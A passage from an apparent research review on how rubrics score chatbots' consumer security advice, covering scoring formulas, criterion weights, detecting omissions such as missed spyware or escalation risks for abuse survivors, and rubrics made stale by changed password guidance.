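| HelpBench's formula, factual criteria only | 11/30 = 37% | 8/30 = 27% |
| HelpBench's formula, every criterion worth one point | 9/14 = 64% | 7/14 = 50% |
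| Subtract for errors, divide by positive points | 6/25 = 24% | 0/25 = 0% |
| The same, factual criteria only | 3/22 = 14% | 0/22 = 0% |

The 24% comes from the method used in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, which has 5,000 conversations and rubrics written by doctors. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The grader adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, so a serious error reduces the total, and then divides the sum by the positive points available. Here the answer earned 11 points and lost 5 for false reassurance, which leaves 6 out of 25.

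Under this method, an answer can score below zero. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which tests models on Saudi dialect and culture, defends negative scores in its own benchmark by arguing that an answer which is wrong and adds fabrications is "actively misleading, not merely unhelpful". The argument applies at least as well to security. Someone who asks about an encrypted vault and is wrongly told that their method is thorough has little reason to ask elsewhere, as they might if they got no answer.

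HealthBench's negative criteria can also describe an omission. Ravichandran and colleagues give the example of a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. An answer earns 10 points for telling the user at the start to call for help, and loses 10 for failing to direct them to emergency care. The product under test, made by the company that ran the evaluation, did not tell the user to call for help. It earned 7 points for mentioning fluids but none of the 8 for the dose of a clotting treatment. On those four criteria it would get 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, or −12%. Under HelpBench's formula it would get 7 out of 35, or 20%.

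Published HealthBench scores may follow slightly different rules. Ravichandran and colleagues' published formula raises any answer's negative score to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which says it follows the official method, lets a conversation score below zero and weights all conversations equally in the average. For HealthBench Professional, a later version of the test, *InclusionMed* (2026) limits only the final average to the reporting range.

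Counting negative scores as zero can raise a model's average substantially. If a model scores 60% on one question and −60% on another, its average is 0% if the negative score stands and 30% if it counts as zero. A company that counted each answer's negative score as zero could therefore make its product look better than rivals whose negative scores were kept.

### Comparing percentages

For a single question, HelpBench's and HealthBench's formulas always put answers in the same order, provided that nobody raises negative scores to zero. If a rubric has P positive points and N negative points, then:

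**HelpBench score = (P × HealthBench score + N) ÷ (P + N)**

On a rubric with 25 positive and 18 negative points, a HealthBench score of 24% would be 56% under HelpBench's scoring, and a score of 0% would be 42%. If every HelpBench rubric had this balance of points, the 18 models' overall average of 82% would be about 69% under HealthBench's scoring.

But the balance of positive and negative points varies between rubrics. One HelpBench question asks why a Tor bridge, a hidden entry point to the Tor anonymity network, conceals the use of Tor. Its factual criteria are worth 13 positive and 8 negative points, and the same delivery criteria as before bring the totals to 16 positive and 18 negative. A reply with no relevant content would score 53% here, compared with 42% on the vault question.

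The choice of formula can change how models compare. If one chatbot answers the vault question perfectly and refuses the Tor question, and another does the reverse, both average 50% on HealthBench's formula. On HelpBench's, the chatbot that refuses the Tor question gets 76% and the other gets 71%, because refusing the Tor question lowers the score less than refusing the vault question.

The value of a point varies between questions too. HelpBench turns each question's points into a percentage before averaging, so every question counts equally. A 5-point criterion therefore makes up 12% of the score for the vault question and 15% for the Tor question, though the experts who assigned the points presumably did not intend one to count more than the other.

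Percentages from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare. A model that scores 82% on HelpBench has not necessarily given better advice than a tool that scores 71% from Which?, and neither figure is the share of advice that was correct. Comparisons are most reliable between models scored on the same questions with the same rubrics and formula. Publishing the score of an empty reply also helps readers see where the scale effectively begins.

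### Who decides what a criterion is worth?

In HelpBench, the experts who wrote a rubric also set its weights, using labels such as "extremely important" with no definition of what the information should be important for. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, gives its rubric writers clearer instructions. A criterion gets +3 if a response without it would be fundamentally flawed and +1 if it is nice to have. It gets −3 only if it describes an error so severe that it makes the response harmful, deeply unethical or completely invalid. A security version could define the weights by what happens to the user, for example by reserving the top penalty for advice that could make them lose money or an account, or put them in physical danger.

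Individual weights can look odd even when experts are in charge. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of a HealthBench rubric for someone whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 6 points for suggesting less texting and more calls, and loses 5 for not telling the user to seek help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse or if numbness develops. Few doctors would defend giving the texting advice more weight than the warning about symptoms.

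Giving every criterion the same weight avoids such arguments, but it can let style outweigh accuracy. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a wrong answer about the capital of France scores higher than the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, an answer can also earn credit several times for the same point if the criteria overlap.

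Yang and colleagues tried to find better weights by asking a language model which criterion in each pair mattered more. They asked in both orders, to cancel out any bias toward the criterion listed first, and calculated the weights from the results. On six sets of paired answers, scoring with these weights identified the better answer only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than scoring with equal weights. Asking the model to assign all the weights at once helped less, and on two of the six sets it did slightly worse than equal weights.

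These gains are for general questions. Yang and colleagues point out that in a specialised field the model may lack the knowledge needed to judge what matters, and suggest using experts' comparisons there. This might suit security, because the experts whom Redmiles and colleagues surveyed struggled to prioritise advice, and choosing between two items at a time is probably easier than ranking hundreds. But comparing every pair would be slow. A rubric with eight factual criteria contains 28 pairs, so 450 such rubrics would require 12,600 comparisons.

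The weight of delivery criteria needs the most scrutiny because they can dominate a comparison between models. They supply 13 of the 43 points (30%) for the vault question and would supply 38% for the Tor question. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 16 percentage points higher than Qwen 3, and the largest change was in negative delivery criteria, which Qwen 3.6 Plus met 34% of the time and Qwen 3 met 86% of the time. Under the vault rubric's weights, that change alone would add about 12 percentage points. Most of the improvement may therefore be in length and style. That could still help users, but a reader who sees only the total score might think the newer model knows much more about security.

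Meiklejohn and colleagues call for user testing to establish how much each delivery criterion should count. They also report results for factual and delivery criteria separately, so readers can discount the delivery results if they wish.

Some benchmarks handle length with a formula instead. HealthBench Professional adjusts scores by answer length, with 2,000 characters as the neutral point. An answer of 4,000 characters loses about 6 percentage points (*KMed-31B Technical Report*, 2026). The same report applies a steeper penalty to a set of difficult HealthBench questions. After the penalty, the medical model KMed-31B scores 25%, with answers averaging about 4,100 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 41%, with answers averaging about 1,700. Based on these lengths, KMed-31B would have led by about 42% to 39% without the length adjustment.

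A character count is objective, and no grader has to decide what the question "warrants". But it includes padding and necessary steps alike. After someone steals a master password, the instruction to change every stored password adds as much to the count as a sympathetic passage of the same length.

The opposite problem is that a weighted average can hide a serious error. On a 43-point rubric, an answer that fails one 5-point criterion and is otherwise perfect gets 88%. That score is dangerously high if the missed criterion was a warning that removing spyware may provoke a violent partner. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this by giving zero to any answer that contains a safety-critical error. If false reassurance about the vault counted as such an error, the answer in the example would score zero.

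A rule like that makes the whole score depend on one yes-or-no decision, so a single grading mistake can wipe out a good answer's score. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) uses a milder rule for some of its criteria. Meeting a criterion fully earns all its points, and meeting it partly can earn half. An omission earns nothing, and an error subtracts half the points. This distinguishes errors from omissions without two criteria for the same fact.

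For consumer security advice, it is probably better to keep the weighted score and also report the share of answers with a dangerous error or omission. A developer can then see whether a higher average came with fewer dangerous answers or only with better-presented ones. Evaluators who keep the mark for each criterion can also recalculate the results with different weights. If two models switch rank when one criterion's weight drops from 5 to 3, the results don't establish which gives better advice.

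## How can a rubric catch a threat that the answer never mentions?

A rubric can catch a missing threat only if the person who wrote it thought of that threat. A grader can look up a false statement, but when an answer never mentions the tracker in a user's car, there is no statement to check. The grader has to know already that a tracker was possible and worth mentioning.

### Why omissions are harder to grade than errors

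Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured this difference in medicine. They made flawed copies of notes from medical consultations, removing a fact from 298 and adding or altering one in 202. A judge model read the transcript of each consultation and scored the original and flawed versions of the note. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at marking down notes with an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at marking down notes with a missing one.

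Rewording the judge's instructions didn't fix this, but making the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped. The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement, and a separate yes-or-no verdict on every fact accounted for the rest. Even then, the more sensitive of two methods that worked this way flagged only 37% of the notes with a missing fact. *AbsenceBench* (2025) had already found that models often fail to notice simple deletions from poems, number sequences and code, and it names rubric-based grading as a use where omissions are subtler.

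A rubric works like the fact list. It replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with closed ones such as "Does the answer warn that a factory reset may not remove the spyware?" These results are also a reason to judge each criterion separately, as in HelpBench, rather than use a checklist to guide one overall mark.

People may be better than models at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as planted errors. But a medical note has a transcript that shows what it should contain. Security advice has no equivalent, so the rubric's list of threats has to come from another source.

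### Blind spots in the rubric itself

One shortcut is to ask a language model to list the threats. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much better at judging whether an item belongs on a list than at writing the list. In one test, models received 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". The largest model scored 0.77 out of 1 when it judged the words one at a time and 0.48 when it listed all the words that fit. Most of the mistakes were omissions. When models reviewed lists with planted mistakes, they detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

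These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, the gap almost disappeared on tasks with a simple rule. No simple rule generates everything a person with an abusive ex should know, so reasoning may help less with security rubrics.

Another shortcut is to build the rubric from chatbots' answers. If none of the answers mentions a shared phone plan, the rubric probably won't either, and no chatbot will lose points for the omission. Adding answers from more chatbots helps only if those chatbots miss different threats. On 7% of HelpBench's questions, all 18 models averaged below 65%.

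The Carnegie Mellon checklists carry both risks. Claude Opus 4.7, which helped draft them, was also one of the five models tested. The researchers removed and merged items in their review, but that doesn't add anything that both drafts left out. Kim and colleagues caution that their scores are "bounded by what the checklists capture".

One of their prompts is a question about whether a smartphone can find hidden cameras. The checklist has nine items, including looking for reflections with a torch, scanning the Wi-Fi network, and contacting the police or the property's managers. None of the items covers the risk that the camera might be recording the search, or that the person who hid it might live with the user. The checklist suits a guest in a holiday flat better than someone whose partner is watching them, and nothing in the prompt shows which of these the user is.

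In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write rubrics from the request alone, before seeing any answers, so that the rubrics would not miss whatever the answers missed. A rubric for planning a walking tour for elderly people, for example, should cover rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request mentions neither. Judge models picked the better of two answers about 27 percentage points more often with the human rubrics than with rubrics they had written themselves. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, model-written rubrics lean towards surface features such as format and length and neglect unstated requirements such as safety.

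The same order would work for security questions. Experts can list the threats first, then read chatbots' answers to find false claims they hadn't expected.

### Starting from a list of threats

Experts forget threats too, so it helps to start with a published list. Prakash and colleagues compiled one from earlier research for their study of technology-facilitated abuse. It separates types of abuse (the harm done) from means of abuse (the tools used). They report 17 types and 28 means, although the published list contains 18 and 29.

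| | Group | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Types | Data and identity | Access to personal data, account compromise, account lockout, deletion of data, exposure of private information, impersonation |
| | Control of devices | Device compromise, device destruction, blocking access to smart devices |
| | Surveillance | Live audio or video, monitoring, tracking |
| | Harassment | Harassment by phone, online harassment, unwanted contact, harassment through smart-home devices, psychological harassment, financial abuse |
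| Means | Personal devices | Phones and tablets, computers, smart devices, connected cars, physical inspection |
| | Secrets | Passwords and PINs, biometrics, recovery questions |
| | Surveillance tools | Spyware, dual-use apps, screen recorders, keyloggers, GPS trackers, trackers that plug into a car's diagnostic port, tags, hidden cameras, listening devices |
| | Communication | Social media, dating apps, other online services, messaging apps, email, spoofing |
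| | Shared access | Shared cloud accounts, shared phone plans |
| | Finding data | Networking tools, reverse lookup directories, backup recovery tools, routers |

Prakash and colleagues used this list to label and select questions, but a rubric writer can use it to find criteria. The writer first identifies the type of abuse, then checks whether each means on the list could explain what the user describes. If a woman's ex always knows where she is, the type is tracking. Spyware, a tag, a GPS tracker, a connected car, a shared cloud account and a shared phone plan could all explain it. A keylogger, which records typing, probably couldn't by itself. The writer then removes any means the question rules out and decides what the user needs to hear about the rest.

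The list can also expose advice aimed at the wrong threat. Prakash and colleagues extracted the individual recommendations from the answers, grouped similar ones and checked which means of abuse had prompted each group. GPT gave tips on finding and removing spyware in response to more than 56% of questions about spyware, screen recorders or keyloggers, where such tips make sense. It also gave them in response to more than 60% of questions about listening devices or shared cloud accounts, where they don't help.

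No list of threats is complete. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) developed 11 categories of misused technology from posts on Reddit's forum about stalking. These include gaming platforms and manipulated images, neither of which Prakash and colleagues list. But the 11 categories are so broad that a rubric writer could overlook the diagnostic port in a car, so it helps to use both lists, which takes little extra work.

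Questions about attacks by strangers need a different list. For a hacked account, the list might cover ways an intruder can keep access after a password change, such as a changed recovery address, a connected app or malware on the owner's computer. That would have helped in the case of the Reddit user whose gaming account stayed open to an intruder after all the standard steps.

### What chatbots left out

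The abuse study shows how much such a list can reveal. Its two raters consulted about three authoritative sources per question and drew on their own expertise. The table lists the main omissions they found in the 268 answers.

| What the answers lacked | Count | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid tipping off the abuser while collecting evidence | 88 | An abuser who finds out may destroy the evidence |
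| A warning that changes could lead to escalation | 80 | Some abusers become more dangerous when they lose access |
| Advice to switch to a new device, vehicle or account | 50 | The abuser may still be watching the old one |
| A warning that spyware can survive a factory reset | 49 | The user may believe the phone is clean |
| A way to check whether someone has removed the phone's built-in restrictions | 47 | Spyware is harder to remove from such a phone |
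| Advice to keep the phone or account as evidence | 46 | The user may need proof later |
| An explanation of how to restore a backup safely | 33 | Restoring apps can bring the spyware back |
| Caution about acting in the presence of spyware or a camera | 33 | The abuser may see what the user is doing |
| Advice to use a safe device to secure accounts | 19 | Spyware could capture the new password |

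Some of these omissions concern details few users would know to ask about. A factory reset, which returns a phone to its original state, removes most spyware. But on a jailbroken or rooted phone (one whose built-in restrictions have been removed), spyware can survive if it is in the part of storage that holds the operating system. None of the four chatbots mentioned this. Nor did they suggest opening a banking app as a simple way to check for jailbreaking or rooting, since such apps usually won't run on these phones. After a reset, it is generally safe to restore photos, contacts and messages, but not apps and their data.

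A user can follow advice both to stop using a phone and to keep it as evidence by moving private activity to a new phone and keeping the old one only to document the abuse. A rubric with a criterion for each piece of advice should make clear that the two are compatible, or a grader may see a contradiction and treat one as a mistake.

The counts are not failure rates, because they don't show how many answers should have contained each warning. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their raters could have missed omissions, so the counts may also be too low. They didn't ask a group of survivors or practitioners to validate the criteria, so some of the expected advice may matter less than the raters thought.

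Some of the omissions were also excusable because of the instructions given to two of the chatbots. The researchers told Aimee and Ruth, both designed for abuse survivors, that the user was currently safe and that the guidance would not put the user at risk. They also told Ruth that the user's device was secure, which made advice to use a safe device less necessary. GPT and Claude, which received no such assurances, account for 56 of the 80 missing warnings about escalation.

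### Good advice for the wrong threat

An answer can seem complete because it contains plenty of sound security advice, even if none of it addresses the user's problem. In 21 cases, the chatbots recommended a VPN against spyware, account hijacking or online harassment. A VPN hides the user's internet address from the sites they visit, but it doesn't remove spyware, keep someone out of an account or stop abusive messages. GPT suggested one to a person whose ex kept trying to hack their accounts.

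Changing passwords was another common recommendation. The researchers counted 16 cases in which it was a poor response to online harassment, including one where an ex had posted a pornographic video of the user. In 11 more, it was a poor response to abuse through shared accounts or devices, which the abuser may control. Such advice gives survivors more work without protecting them.

A grader who checks sentences one at a time could miss this problem, because a VPN does mask an internet address. A negative criterion therefore has to name both the advice and the threat. "States or implies that a VPN protects against spyware" targets the mistake, whereas "Recommends a VPN" would also penalise a sensible suggestion about public Wi-Fi.

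HelpBench, which tested newer models, found similar failures. Besides the spyware answers that ignored the risk of violence, Meiklejohn and colleagues report a model's answer to a question about hiding a location from an abuser. The model suggested wearing a disguise to a shop because "abusers rarely go to stores midday". This answer considers the abuser but relies on an invented fact about how abusers behave.

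HelpBench also found overlooked risks that no list of attackers would reveal. The 18 models averaged 53% on the question about the encrypted vault, where the user's own method creates the danger. The Taobao user's new accounts are a similar case. A rubric writer should also list what the user has already done and what they seem to believe, and check whether any of it is unsafe. The model that dismissed possible location tracking as mere intimidation made a different error from overlooking the threat. A criterion for that question should require the answer to treat tracking as a real possibility.

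### A worked example

Suppose a user asks, "Has my ex put spyware on my phone, and how do I remove it?" The research group at NYU suggests considering who controls the device and whether a change could expose the user's intentions, trigger retaliation or destroy evidence. Those questions and the list of means lead to a five-part threat model.

The adversary is an ex who knows the user well and may be able to guess passwords and the answers to security questions. The ex may have had access to the phone and may be able to see what the user does on it. The ex could also monitor the user through a shared cloud account, a shared phone plan or a tracker. Removing the spyware could alert the ex and destroy evidence. Recovery depends on whether resetting the phone removes the spyware and on what the user restores afterwards.

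Now take this invented answer:

> It's possible if your ex has had your phone. Look for apps you don't recognise. To remove spyware, save your photos and contacts, do a factory reset, and reinstall your apps from the official store. Then change your passwords and turn on two-factor authentication. A VPN will give you extra protection.

The table lists criteria drawn from the threat model and shows the answer's grade under HelpBench's formula. The points are illustrative, and there are no delivery criteria.

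| Part of the threat model | Criterion | Points | Did the answer meet it? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Says that an ex who knows too much about the user's phone activity may be using spyware | +3 | No | 0 |
| Adversary | Says that the ex may know or guess passwords or security answers | +3 | No | 0 |
| Access | States or implies that someone who has had the phone could have installed spyware | +2 | Yes | 2 |
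| Access | Advises getting help or changing passwords on a device the ex cannot reach | +5 | No | 0 |
| Other channels | Mentions a shared account, a shared phone plan or a separate tracker | +5 | No | 0 |
| Consequences | Warns that removing spyware may alert the ex and lead to escalation | +5 | No | 0 |
| Consequences | Suggests preserving evidence before removal | +3 | No | 0 |
| Recovery | States or implies that a factory reset removes most spyware | +3 | Yes | 3 |
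| Recovery | States or implies that the user should not restore apps from a backup | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recovery | Says that spyware can survive a reset on a jailbroken or rooted phone | +2 | No | 0 |
| Wrong threat | States or implies that a VPN protects against spyware | −3 | Yes | 0 |
| False reassurance | States or implies that removing spyware ends all of the ex's access | −5 | No | 5 |

The answer earns 13 of 42 points, or 31%, while an empty reply would get 19%. Apart from the sentence about the VPN, everything in the answer is reasonable, and its advice on backups is better than much of what the abuse study found. It loses most of its points because it treats the problem as a faulty phone and ignores the possibility that someone is monitoring it.

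If the rubric writer had worked from answers like this one, the rubric might contain only the criteria on access to the phone, the factory reset, the backup and false reassurance, and this answer would then score 13 out of 13.

### Coverage against overload

Covering more threats usually takes more words, and survivors who read the answers in the abuse study complained about length. HelpBench discourages long answers with penalties of 3 points for excess actions and 2 for excess information. But its harassment example counts collecting evidence as excess, while Prakash and colleagues expect an answer to cover evidence collection.

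HelpBench's detailed rules make the conflict worse because an action counts as excessive if it is relevant only in a hypothetical future, and much safety advice is about what to do if something happens. The rule about users who only want information makes an exception for actions that prevent likely harm, such as checking for malware on a device that probably has it. The rule that contains the harassment example has no such exception, so a grader could penalise a careful safety plan for being long.

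Each penalty also applies only once, so a chatbot loses 3 points for the first unnecessary action and none for later ones. Once it has lost all 5 points, listing more threats can only raise its score. A penalty that grew with the number of unnecessary actions would avoid this, but graders would then have to agree on how many were unnecessary.

The results for individual models suggest that coverage and restraint can go together. GPT 5.0 met 85% of the positive factual criteria and only 14% of the negative delivery criteria, which penalise excess and poor tone. Two other models, taken alone, would suggest a trade-off. Grok 4 met the most positive factual criteria (89%) but also 34% of the negative delivery criteria, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 met the fewest positive factual criteria (75%) and only 13% of the negative delivery criteria. Qwen 3 met 86% of the negative delivery criteria and 83%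 of the positive factual ones, so its faults in delivery did not come with better coverage.

The spyware question shows how a short answer can cover more. The invented answer above has 52 words. This one has 65:

> It's possible. Removing spyware can alert your ex, so if that might put you in danger, I'd first call a domestic abuse helpline from a phone your ex has never had. Your ex could also be tracking you through a shared cloud account, a shared phone plan or a tracker in your car. When it's safe, I'd do a factory reset and not restore your apps from a backup.

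It earns 29 of 42 points (69%), more than twice the score of the answer that recommends a VPN. It omits evidence, passwords, signs of spyware and the chance that a reset will fail, but puts the most urgent warning first. On the narrow rubric with four criteria, it would earn 11 of 13 points (85%) and score below the VPN answer. A rubric with missing criteria can therefore rank the more dangerous answer first.

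### Deciding which threats must count

The usual way to limit length is to rank the threats by severity and likelihood and give points only for the most important ones. Severity needs a written definition. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same medical details, the models barely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two models with a written scale reached 0.66, although the models and the set of details also differed. A scale for security advice could put physical danger at the top, followed by lasting loss of money or accounts, and then inconvenience.

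Likelihood is harder to estimate. Tabassum and colleagues found social media or messaging platforms in 40.3% of the posts they collected and manipulated images in 1.2%, but they warn against treating these figures as estimates of how common each form of abuse is. The user's account is often a better guide. If the ex knows about conversations that took place away from the phone, a listening device becomes more likely. The ranking should also include innocent explanations. Meiklejohn and colleagues criticise an answer that called a login "incredibly alarming" without considering that a family might share the account.

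Ranking each threat separately can still produce a poor shortlist. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) describes a system that generated many candidate criteria from documents and selected a few. The candidates covered most of what the reference rubrics required, but the selected ones missed much of it. The paper recommends choosing criteria that complement one another. In the spyware example, three criteria concern recovery. A rubric with room for only five criteria should probably keep one of these and use the other four for a safe device, other channels, escalation and evidence.

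Some warnings are so important that an answer's other points shouldn't make up for leaving them out. Evaluators can mark these as must-have criteria in the rubric and report separately how many answers miss one. Tabassum and colleagues similarly labelled damaging guidance separately from accuracy and relevance. They found it in 19.6% of the chatbot answers they checked by hand, and every chatbot gave some guidance that failed to account for the risk of escalation.

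Reporting errors and omissions separately also shows which causes more harm. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of medical answers, does this, and all six models did more harm by omission. GPT-5.2 had the lowest average for harmful errors (0.09) and the second-highest for harmful omissions (1.13). Eighteen empty replies, each with an omission score of 4, account for about half of its omission total. An empty reply contains no errors, so a test that counted only errors would score it as harmless.

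Capping the score of an answer that misses a must-have criterion is stricter than reporting the miss separately but milder than giving the answer zero. With a cap of 50%, an answer that met every criterion for the spyware question except the warning about escalation would fall from 88% to 50%. A nearly complete answer would then look the same as a mediocre one, so separate reporting is usually better.

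Must-have criteria should also depend on the question. A warning about a violent ex is essential for the spyware question, but it would be strange in an answer to someone who downloaded a suspicious file from a stranger. If a rubric writer adds the same safety warnings to every question, chatbots that include them will score well and users will learn to skip the warnings.

The user may know things that make half the list unnecessary. A chatbot could ask whether the ex pays for the phone plan, and drop that threat if the answer is no. Existing tests grade a single reply, so they do little to reward such questions. In the abuse study, Aimee and Ruth were even told not to ask for more details. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest future work on whether to give one exhaustive reply or guide the user through a conversation.

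A rubric could give part of the credit for a threat when the chatbot asks a question that would reveal it. The question would have to be specific, such as "Does your ex share your cloud account?" rather than "Can you tell me more?" A question should not earn credit in place of an urgent warning, because the user may act before replying. Someone who is about to reset a phone needs to hear about escalation in the first message, even if the chatbot also asks questions.

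## Against what is a factual claim checked, and what happens when it goes out of date?

Evaluators check an answer's claims against authoritative sources because an expert's memory is not reliable enough. The experts who rated web advice for Redmiles and colleagues, for example, marked NIST's position on password changes as harmful. Evaluators still have to choose the sources, which sometimes disagree and often change.

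### Agreeing on the sources first

In a study of technology-facilitated abuse by Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, two raters independently looked for sources relevant to a question and the chatbot's answer. They agreed on a list of sources before grading the answer against it, and used their own expertise to fill gaps.

The raters first checked claims against information from organisations in several countries that support survivors. Those organisations didn't cover some niche technologies and products, so the raters could also use more direct sources. These included the mobile carrier for a question about a phone plan, and the program's own documentation for a question about FlexiSPY, a commercial spyware program.

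The raters used an average of 2.95 sources per question. For a question from a user who feared that an ex was hijacking an account to impersonate them, the raters consulted a US network against domestic violence (NNEDV), a British online safety charity (SWGfL) and the antivirus company Bitdefender.

If two raters agree on sources before grading, they judge the same evidence even when their grades differ, and neither can defend a grade by finding a new page that supports it. But these raters chose their sources after seeing the answer, because they had to check every claim in it, and this could bias their search. If the answer recommends a VPN, raters may find several good pages about VPNs and none about shared phone plans. It is probably safer to search using only the question first, and then look up any remaining claims in the answer.

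The researchers couldn't check every claim against documents. In ten cases, the chatbots listed static on calls, odd text messages or pop-ups as signs of spyware. The researchers marked this wrong because they had not found these signs reliable in their own work at clinics for survivors. That experience may well be the best evidence available, but another team can't look it up. By contrast, when the chatbots recommended radio-frequency detectors to find hidden devices, as they did 11 times, the researchers could cite published evidence that such detectors are largely ineffective.

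Some facts also depend on the country. The raters counted advice to use GPS jammers as an error because jamming is illegal in the United States, even though one chatbot had told the user to check local laws.

Meiklejohn and colleagues looked up facts when they wrote the HelpBench rubrics, before the main grading. Each rubric then applied to 90 answers, five from each of 18 models, so a mistake in a rubric could produce 90 wrong marks. The second expert's review therefore matters more than it would for a single answer.

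### Misconceptions in 2023

The earliest of these studies shows that results can depend heavily on the answer key. On 14 and 15 March 2023, Chen and colleagues tested Bard and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) on their set of 122 misconceptions. These covered six topics: blockchain (25), privacy and anonymity tools (25), malware and device security (21), web security and privacy (20), internet-connected devices (17), and law and regulation (14).

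Two researchers labelled each reply by its stance. A reply counted as correct if it rejected the misconception, as an error if it supported it, and as neither if it partly supported it or took no position. When asked once, Bard rejected 72% of the misconceptions and ChatGPT 70%. The researchers then repeated each question four more times and separately asked four paraphrases of it. The table shows the error rates.

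| How the researchers asked | Bard | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 26.2% | 16.4% |
| Five times in the same words | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Once in the original words and once in each of four paraphrases | 39.3% | 33.6% |

Chen and colleagues counted a misconception as an error if any of the five replies supported it, so the increase between the first two rows doesn't mean that repeating a question makes a chatbot less accurate. A chatbot that independently gave a wrong reply one time in ten would have an error rate of 10% when asked once and 41% under this rule. The second and third rows are fairer to compare because both involve five replies, and they suggest that rewording a question did produce more errors.

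Even that comparison is flawed because some paraphrases changed the claim. One misconception is that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, treats pseudonymised data "exactly like any other personal data". All four paraphrases that the paper prints omit "exactly". The weaker claim is closer to the truth, since pseudonymised data still counts as personal data under the GDPR. A chatbot that agreed with the weaker claim was therefore less wrong than the score indicates.

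Legal claims also had some of the highest error rates. ChatGPT supported 6 of the 14 when asked about each once. One was that consent under the GDPR must be "explicit", which the researchers marked as false because the law distinguishes explicit consent from unambiguous consent. Few consumers would know the difference, so a rubric for consumer advice needs to specify whether an answer must draw such distinctions or only lead the user to the right decision.

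The key came from research papers about what the public believes. One misconception came from work published in 2006, and the rest from work published between 2014 and 2023. A claim about a technology can be false when a paper is published and true several years later, so old papers are useful for finding misconceptions but are weak evidence that those claims are still false.

Chen and colleagues also asked the chatbots for their sources. ChatGPT, which couldn't browse the web at the time, gave 946 web addresses, and only 32% of them led to a page that existed or had ever been archived. Bard gave 66, and 79% of them did. When wrong answers came with working links, about a quarter of those links, on average, led to pages that correctly debunked the misconception. A grader therefore has to read a cited page before treating it as support.

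### Old advice in new answers

In *Assessment of LLM Responses to End-user Security Questions* (first published in 2024 and later presented at the ACSAC 2025 security conference), Prakash, Lee and colleagues studied replies to 900 end-user questions across seven areas of security. They graded the replies for accuracy, thoroughness, relevance and directness, using an average of 1.7 trusted sources per question. That is fewer than in the abuse study, probably because many of the questions were narrow.

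Their abstract describes an evaluation of three models on 900 questions, but only GPT answered all 900. Meiklejohn and colleagues accordingly describe the study as an examination of 900 ChatGPT responses. Llama and Gemini received only the questions that GPT had answered imperfectly, probably no more than about 500 each. A count of errors across the three models therefore can't give an error rate for all 900 questions.

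*Semi-Automated Detection of Gaps in LLM Security Knowledge* (Chai, Sun and Staddon, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. Jessica Staddon worked on both studies. Newer versions have replaced all three models, so the recurring types of error are now more useful than the scores.

Some answers were out of date, repeating advice that had once been standard. Llama's claim that a lock icon shows a site is legitimate is probably an example. Others overstated what a technology can do or recommended security products too readily. All three models endorsed VPNs as protection against identity theft, for example, although a VPN does nothing about personal details that a thief already has. Other answers were incomplete or indirect. Many gave faulty menu directions, but checking those takes a different method from looking up a fact.

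Stale claims are worth labeling separately from claims that were never true, because the two call for different remedies. A developer might reduce stale advice by giving the chatbot current documents, but this is less likely to help if the chatbot repeats a familiar falsehood even when the documents contradict it. The harm to the user may be the same, so both kinds of claim should lose the same number of points.

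### How password advice changed

For years, organisations made people change their passwords every few months. In 2017 NIST said organisations "should not" require periodic changes, and in its 2025 revision it strengthened this to "shall not". In both editions, NIST tells organisations to force a change if there is evidence of compromise. Purdue University's security research centre, CERIAS (2026), describes periodic changes as "mostly wasted effort" that led to predictable workarounds and pushed people toward weaker passwords reused across systems.

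Suppose a user asks how often to change their email password, and a chatbot replies, "Every three months, and immediately if someone gets in." The table shows how this reply scores under a rubric written before the advice changed and under a current one. The points are illustrative.

| Rubric | Criterion | Points | Did the answer meet it? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Recommends changing the password at regular intervals | +5 | Yes | 5 |
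| Old | Recommends changing it after a compromise | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Old | Says that regular changes are unnecessary | −3 | No | 3 |
| Current | Says that regular changes are unnecessary | +5 | No | 0 |
| Current | Recommends changing it after a compromise | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Current | Recommends changing the password at regular intervals | −3 | Yes | 0 |

The answer gets 13 out of 13 under the old rubric and 5 out of 13 (38%) under the current one. An answer that recommends a change only after a compromise would get these scores reversed. An outdated rubric can therefore rank the better answer below the worse one, and its scores look as precise as those from a correct rubric.

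The current rubric also goes slightly beyond its source. NIST's rule is for organisations that run login systems, and it covers forced password changes, not changes people choose to make. The argument for applying it to consumers is that people who have to keep inventing passwords tend to invent bad ones. That argument is much weaker for someone whose password manager generates a random password each time. For that user, regular changes are mostly a waste of time, and a 3-point penalty may be too harsh.

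Knowing the reason for the rule also helps identify when it doesn't apply. A user whose partner may know the password has grounds to suspect a compromise, so a chatbot shouldn't tell them that no change is necessary.

### What to record for each fact

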